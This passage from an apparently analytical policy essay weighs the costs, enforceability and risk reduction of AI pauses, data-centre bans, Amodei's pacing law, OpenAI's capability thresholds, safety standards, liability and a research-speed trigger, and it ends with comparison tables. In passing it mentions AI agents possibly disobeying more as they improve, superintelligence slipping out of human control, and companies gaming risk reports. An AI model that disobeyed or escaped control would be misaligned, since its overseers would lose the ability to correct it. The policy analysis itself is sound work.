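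ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, opposes a national moratorium. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would put the money into better algorithms, keep using their existing data centres, or build in countries such as the United Arab Emirates. They cite the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that training a model equal to OpenAI's GPT-2 once cost about $43,000 and now costs $73. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the cost has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. Leahy and Alfour credit better algorithms, but some of the fall comes from cheaper computing.

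Their point about existing data centres is the most convincing. A training run ten times the size of Astra's would need roughly 5% to 13% of the AI chips that companies owned at the end of 2025, so developers could train several more generations of models without building any new data centres.

Leahy and Alfour also argue that a national moratorium would be unilateral disarmament because China would keep building AI. They want a worldwide ban on superintelligence that takes effect once enough countries have joined. So they reject a data-centre ban as too narrow, and their alternative would have most of the drawbacks of a ban on training.

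### Laws that slow development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law on frontier AI. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully companies build AI, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

Under the principles described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could block its training, use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with almost the same access as employees, much as supervisors do in banks.

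Amodei would also slow development directly. He worries about full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A regulator would set capability thresholds and could stop any model that crossed one without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers these thresholds to a cap on computing power but doesn't suggest values for them.

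The waiting period would delay companies little today. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster. In a 90-day wait, researchers using the old model do what would take 75 days with the new one, so the wait sets the company back 15 days. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the setback would be 81 days. The rule has the most effect when AI is speeding up research the most, but the setback can never exceed 90 days per model unless the regulator extends the wait. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers such waits too short and says that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

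The thresholds could cost far more. If a regulator set one just above today's best models and no company could meet the safety standard, frontier training would stop until one could. That would be a conditional pause, although Amodei opposes pauses. A lenient regulator could instead set the threshold so high that it never affected anyone.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want limits on how much more capable than people a superintelligence may become. They think even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before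 passing each threshold. The first test would be whether people can monitor what the model is doing.

OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a one-in-ten probability has a perplexity of ten, and lower is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate but is of little use to a regulator judging danger, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, UA.News reports.

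Altman and Brockman give the government no particular role and don't say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Yet they complain that OpenAI has to make safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". A law would address both complaints better than a voluntary standard. It could also protect companies from competition law, which may forbid them from agreeing to slow down. Amodei said in September that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

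Both schemes depend on what outsiders can see. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run it delayed, or will see when the run starts. Embedded evaluators could check such dates. However, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because the laboratories also want to protect their intellectual property. He doubts that anyone could set requirements for a risk report that a company determined to cheat couldn't easily game.

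Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise the more basic objection that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the law would do little to reduce risk, though it would also add little cost.

Such a law is more likely than a ban. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want to legislate once they control Congress in January, though Trump could veto a bill. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI doubts that Anthropic will help. The only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

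An American law would not bind China, which is unlikely to slow down voluntarily. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the September proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months in some cases. If each model's waiting period reduced that lead by the full 90 days, two models would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a twelve-month lead. If each reduced it by 15 days, a six-month lead would last for twelve models.

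### Safety standards and liability

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from technology, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, defended the statement against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, in the Cognitive Revolution podcast debate *Superintelligence*.

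Ball objected that a law would have to define superintelligence. By about 2030 he expects an AI that has solved the great open problems of mathematics and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He doubts it would be dangerous, but a broad definition would ban it. He also argued that researchers have to build at least parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. In his view, only an approved group could do that under a ban, and its monopoly might be dangerous too.

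Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. A company would have to show independent experts that its model was safe enough, as drug makers do. If it couldn't show that the model would stay under control, the experts would reject it. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. The usual estimate is that it harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them in the United States, because the American drug regulator had refused to approve it. Tegmark said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, but the actual history supports his argument better, because the regulator prevented harm by demanding evidence first.

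Ball answered that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, for example, and who manages risk at the company that makes it, but they don't ask for proof that a plane will never crash. Tegmark agreed but said regulators also want to know how many hours a plane flies on average between failures. Engineers can estimate that because they have seen many failures. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence, so a standard for it would have to rely much more on argument.

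For the most capable systems, Tegmark's standard could amount to a ban. He says most scientists in the field have no idea how to control something vastly smarter than people. If he is right, no company could meet the standard for such a system. The economic cost would then be close to that of a ban, though companies could still sell any system that met the standard. If a model might be dangerous before it leaves the laboratory, experts would also have to review it before training, as well as before sale.

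When asked for the probability of catastrophe, Ball said 0.01%, but he later said he had made the figure up on the spot. If a life is valued at $10 million, entirely removing a 0.01% risk would be worth $1,000 per American, or $340 billion in total. That is less than the lower estimate of a pause's first-year cost, $410 billion. So Ball would have reason to oppose a pause even if he thought it would work perfectly.

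Liability would leave companies free to build what they liked but make them pay for harm. It works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If an AI killed a million Americans, the loss would be $10 trillion at the same value of $10 million a life, but a company worth $1 trillion could pay at most a tenth of that. A 1% chance of that disaster is an expected loss of $100 billion to society and at most $10 billion to the company. If everyone died, nobody could sue. Amodei wants to keep existing liability, even for companies that obey the new law, but doesn't think it is enough alone. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

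### Stopping when AI does the research

The plan to stop once AI speeds up AI research thirtyfold comes from a commenter's description of Redwood Research's position in 2025. The commenter added that the plan might have changed, so it is better to judge it as an idea than as Redwood's policy. Under Plan A, development also continues for years before it stops.

A later stop would let people enjoy years of better models first, and the AI available by then could help make its successors safe. If it sped up safety research thirtyfold too, a two-month halt would allow five years' worth of it. That is optimistic, because some experiments can't be hurried and researchers would be relying on systems they did not yet know how to trust.

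But at thirty times the normal speed, a year's progress takes 12 days. A government that acted a month late would allow two and a half years' worth of progress beyond the intended limit. It would also need a reliable measure of the speed-up. According to Diario TI, the independent evaluator METR reported that Anthropic's rate of progress had almost doubled in a year, mostly because of Anthropic's own AI. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. If companies also withheld evidence as the rate approached thirtyfold, governments might not learn of the speed-up in time.

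### Whether preventing catastrophe means slowing AI

The same commenter thought that other plans for preventing catastrophe would have some of the same drawbacks as a ban, because they slow AI too. Amodei's change of mind supports this. In September, he wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly.

Preventing some catastrophes doesn't require slowing AI development. For instance, companies that sell DNA could screen orders, which would make it harder for a terrorist to build a virus with a chatbot's help. A slowdown would be unnecessary if researchers learned to control superintelligence before anyone could build it. The claim that a slowdown is necessary is most convincing to people who think safety research is falling behind AI capabilities.

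Even then, the costs could differ. In the earlier case where AI raises growth to 3.5%, a one-year delay would leave output 1.4% lower after twenty years, about a tenth of the loss from a ten-year pause. A two-year delay would leave it 3% lower, about a fifth of that loss. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, but Scher and colleagues doubt that even five years would be enough.

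A law that held development to half its natural pace indefinitely could cause much of the loss that McCluskey forecasts, even without a pause.

### What waiting costs

If a stop will eventually be necessary, delaying it could make it more expensive, because AI is becoming a larger part of the economy. The table compares the same two percentage falls in 2026 and 2028. One is the earlier guess that a pause would cut investment by 45%, and the other is the immediate 43% fall that McCluskey forecasts for the four groups of AI companies combined.

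| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $725 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| Investment lost in a 45% fall | $326 billion | $620 billion |
| American output lost, if 75% of the investment is imported | $82 billion | $155 billion |
| Market value of AI companies | $35 trillion | $37 trillion |
| Market value lost in a 43% fall | $15 trillion | $16 trillion |

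The investment figure for 2028 assumes that spending grows at the rate expected for 2027. The $37 trillion is McCluskey's forecast for just before his pause, and the $35 trillion assumes that AI companies made up the same share of the S&P 500 in September 2026.

Waiting almost doubles the loss from cancelled investment but hardly changes the fall in market value. Share prices already include much of the growth that investors expect, so they don't have to rise as fast as spending does. McCluskey may also have set his 2028 values too low, since by September 2026 the index was already close to his total. If Capital Economics is right that AI investment will fall in 2028, waiting could make a stop cheaper. Debt is a stronger reason to act early, because if companies keep borrowing to build data centres, lenders will lose more when the orders stop.

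The main argument for waiting is that governments would know more. By 2028 they might have learned whether AI speeds up economic growth and whether agents disobey more often as they improve. Inspectors might also have equipment to reliably distinguish training from inference.

Better verification could make a pause much more effective. In the earlier example, a pause with a 70% chance of holding lowered the risk by only 0.25 percentage points on average, because a failed pause raised it. If two years of work on verification increased the chance of success to 90%, the average reduction would be 0.75 points. Waiting would then be better only if the chance of catastrophe during those two years was below 0.5%.

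Inspectors would also have a harder job by then, even with better instruments. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 11,000 in two years, which is close to the smallest number that satellites can reliably find.

Governments might also be slow to act on what they had learned. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions with Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Governments could develop verification, pass the laws and negotiate the treaty now, without ordering a stop. That would have few downsides and would shorten the delay if they later decided to order one.

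### The alternatives side by side

The growth percentages are the output lost after twenty years if AI would otherwise have raised growth to 3.5%. The other entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Measure | Immediate loss | Growth given up | Risk removed | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or ban on frontier training | 1.3% to 2.6% of a year's output for a two-year pause; probably more for a ban | 3% for a two-year pause, 25% for a lasting ban | Possibly most of it if the measure holds; it could add risk if one country cheats | Needs the United States, China and inspectors, and gets harder as training becomes more efficient |
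| State and local bans on data centres | Very small nationally | Almost none | Almost none | Easy locally, but developers can build elsewhere |
| National ban on new data centres | Up to 0.6% of output from lost investment, plus the effect of lower share prices | Increases as computing becomes scarcer | Some, but existing data centres can still train new models | Easy at home; companies could build abroad |
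| Amodei's legal pacing | Small, unless a threshold halts training | 1% to 3% for a total delay of one or two years | Depends on thresholds that nobody has set | One country can do it, but evaluators need real access and China would not be bound |
| Safety standards | Small if models pass; close to a ban's if none can | Depends on how long approval takes | Large only if experts can recognise a dangerous model before it does harm | Needs a capable regulator and agreed tests |
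| Liability | Small | Small | Little for the worst disasters | Courts can enforce it, but companies can't pay for the largest losses |
| Stop when AI speeds up research thirtyfold | None at first, unless investors expect the stop; possibly larger later | Little before the stop, then possibly more per year than today | Large if governments stop in time, little if they are late | Hardest, because a month's delay could matter and cheats would have better AI |
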